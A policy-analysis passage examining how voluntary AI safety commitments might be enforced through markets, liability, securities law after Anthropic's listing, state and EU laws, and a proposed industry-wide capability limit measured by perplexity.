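Maurer's theory of private standards applies only where there are a few large buyers and where suppliers cannot survive without their business. AI companies do have high fixed costs, but only a few can supply the best models, and many customers want those models. A government could increase buyer pressure by purchasing only from companies that meet a safety standard, much as NSTM-6 does for synthetic DNA. OpenAI has proposed such a condition as part of a federal framework.

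Staff are harder to replace than customers, which should give them influence. After employees protested against military work in 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford notes in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Google later dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel, and withdrew the promise in 2025. At OpenAI, the leaders of a team studying how to control highly capable AI resigned in May 2024, and one complained publicly that safety had come second to products. Fortune reported that the team had never received the fifth of OpenAI's computing power it had been promised. In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion, nearly twice its valuation at the start of the year.

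Professional norms might restrain a company before anyone resigns, but only if staff agree on what good practice is. Unlike doctors, AI researchers have no licence to lose, and they disagree about which experiments are too dangerous. A researcher who thinks a promise has become pointless may in good conscience help to weaken it.

Insurers have mostly tried to avoid covering AI risks. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer that refuses cover doesn't inspect companies or reward careful ones with lower premiums. Nuclear operators had to satisfy their insurer because they could not operate without cover, whereas AI companies can release models without insurance against a catastrophe.

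A company without insurance can still face a lawsuit. Wildeford explains that courts often judge negligence by what others in the industry do, so a safety practice that began as a promise can become a legal standard. But an injured person needs evidence, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI companies disclose too little about their tests and safeguards for outsiders to verify safety claims or establish who is liable. It proposes documentation like that required in industries such as nuclear energy and aviation software.

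The largest disasters would cost more than any company could pay. Reddy, discussing the same problem in nuclear power, argues that beyond this point extra spending on safety no longer reduces a company's expected costs. That is true of measures that make a disaster smaller, but not of those that make it less likely. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. Halving the damage would save the company nothing, since it would be bankrupt either way. Halving the chance would save the company $0.5 billion on average, and would save society as a whole, including the company, $5 billion. The company therefore has some incentive to prevent a disaster, but only about a tenth as much as it should.

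### What Anthropic's stock-market listing changes

Before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, people who relied on its safety promises would have struggled to find grounds to sue if it broke them. The listing gave shareholders such grounds. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a materially false statement in its offering documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. To sue over later statements, they have to show intent or recklessness.

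The listing may therefore make Anthropic more careful about what it says. It announced in one of those offering documents that it had reached the research threshold, and leaving this out could have been expensive. Companies normally get some legal protection for predictions that turn out wrong, but Congress excluded initial public offerings from the main provision.

Shareholders can recover only if the false statement cost them money. If Anthropic secretly skipped a safety test and its shares didn't fall when the news came out, they would have little to claim, however dangerous the omission. Early signs don't suggest that criticism of Anthropic's safety record lowers its share price. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares rose 17 percent on their first day, a day after critics published a statement calling the company unsafe.

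A listed company can also reduce its legal risk by promising less. Courts usually dismiss complaints about vague statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A promise to delay any model that fails a named test would be much easier to sue over. Google has been listed since 2004, but it still released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model card.

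### Laws that now stand behind the promises

A government backstop needs a law that responds to how companies behave and a penalty they would notice. By December 2026, the position was:

| Law | Status | Main requirements | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation |
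| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
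| Federal law on frontier safety | Bills only | – | – |

SB 53 is good evidence that voluntary practice can become law. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and two years later California required every large frontier developer to have one. California can now fine a company that breaks its own published framework or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

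SB 53 lets companies write their own safety frameworks. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more demanding promises in a different document. Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so in February it could drop its promise to pause without violating its SB 53 framework.

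Vague wording can also weaken a promise that has the force of law. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. OpenAI had worded the requirement ambiguously, so both readings were possible.

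The fines differ greatly in size. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. If that pace held for a year, a fine of 3 percent of its turnover would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum. A California investigation could still do more damage than the fine by revealing internal documents.

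The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act's duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The code has firmer legal backing than the EU's disinformation code, because a company that leaves the AI code keeps the underlying duties for its models. The Commission has had the power to enforce those duties only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect.

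These laws may also miss some capable models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that a company can make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. In the paper's example, a capability that would normally need 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more computation when it answers, which would put the model below the EU's threshold.

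Much of the federal debate has been about whether states should regulate AI at all. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. His order could not repeal them, but it made their future less certain. A company that expects Congress to override SB 53 or a court to strike it down has less reason to spend money complying.

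AI companies have proposed their own versions of a federal law. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that the federal government has classified intelligence and expertise that no company can replicate. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, objects that the blueprint's main requirements, such as outside audits, depend on earlier steps it doesn't spell out. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it proved in court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite that part. A federal law could therefore replace the existing backstop with a weaker one.

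Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. The bill gives companies a reason to keep their voluntary commitments only if they think their conduct affects whether it passes.

### An agreement to limit capabilities together

A promise that binds every leading company would avoid the competitive pressure that probably led Anthropic to drop its pause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed such a promise. AI companies would agree on how far their models may exceed human abilities, and could raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate (Constantin, 2026).

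The companies would first need a way to measure capability. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that perplexity gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and that the limits would rest on it only partly. For a text of N pieces, where the model gave probability pᵢ to the piece that actually came next, the formula is

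Perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/p_N)^(1/N)

If a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the companies would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that doing so was safe.

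Anyone with access to a model's predictions can calculate the measure cheaply. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could train a model to be slightly worse at predicting the test text without making it worse at anything else. Kaplan also warned that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without improving its predictions. They would then reach the same capabilities by a method the limit doesn't cover.

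Ansari's objection to training thresholds also applies here, because a model with the same perplexity can do more if it reasons for longer. Companies could use a set of difficult tasks instead, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Even with a good measure, each company would have to trust that its rivals weren't training a stronger model in secret. Suppose two companies agree to a limit for 12 months. Each earns 8 a month if both respect the limit and 4 if both race. A company that races while the other holds back earns 10 a month until the other finds out and races too. If that takes h months, the first company earns 10h + 4(12 − h) over the year, compared with 96 for keeping to the limit. It therefore gains from cheating only if the breach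 stays hidden for more than eight months.

That calculation assumes that a head start is worth nothing once the other company starts racing. If the cheating company's better model instead helps build the next one, so that the company keeps earning 7 a month instead of 4, cheating becomes worthwhile after only four months. The numbers are invented, but they show why the speed-up that METR measured makes an agreement harder to keep. Inspectors would have to find a breach sooner, and METR's assessment alone took 11 weeks.

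American competition law is another obstacle. Competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society ban competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might be more lenient toward an agreement on AI safety, especially if the government had approved it, but companies would want an exemption from Congress before relying on that leniency. A company takes less legal risk by making a conditional promise on its own, as Anthropic has done, though rivals may not follow.

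The agreement would also need to cover foreign companies or allow for them. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, so American companies could hold to a limit for about that long before they had to raise it or let Chinese companies pass them. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems. Companies cannot settle that competition by private agreement, and governments have not agreed on any limit.

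OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless gain something by discussing a limit in public. Each has now said it would accept restraint if others did too, which makes it harder for either to claim its rival refuses to cooperate. Neither has had to give anything up so far. Their willingness will be tested when one of them has a model that would break a proposed limit and a competitor is about to release a similar one.

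### Speed, disagreement and irreversible harm

INPO inspects a nuclear site every two years, and a reactor changes little between inspections. AI companies release several models in that time. If Anthropic's progress has really doubled in speed, it now does in two years what used to take four, so an inspection could be badly out of date before the next one. Voluntary practices also have less time to develop into law. Wildeford points out that aviation had decades to turn airlines' practices into regulations, and INPO took about nine years to establish its authority at Peach Bottom.

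AI researchers disagree about whether catastrophe is likely, what would cause it and which measurements would reveal it, whereas nuclear engineers agree that a meltdown is bad and can measure a worker's radiation dose. METR and Anthropic looked at much of the same private data and drew somewhat different conclusions about whether a threshold had been crossed, and METR's evaluators were not unanimous. When experts disagree this much, a company that breaks the spirit of a promise can find respectable people to defend it, and its peers may sincerely doubt that it has done anything wrong.

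Most safety programmes began after an accident that frightened people but left the industry intact. Three Mile Island led to INPO, and Wildeford cites a 1911 Pennsylvania dam collapse that killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. But an AI catastrophe might be too large for anyone to correct the mistake afterwards. Smaller accidents could serve as warnings, and the 2026 break-ins did help bring companies to the White House, but the industry cannot count on smaller accidents coming first.
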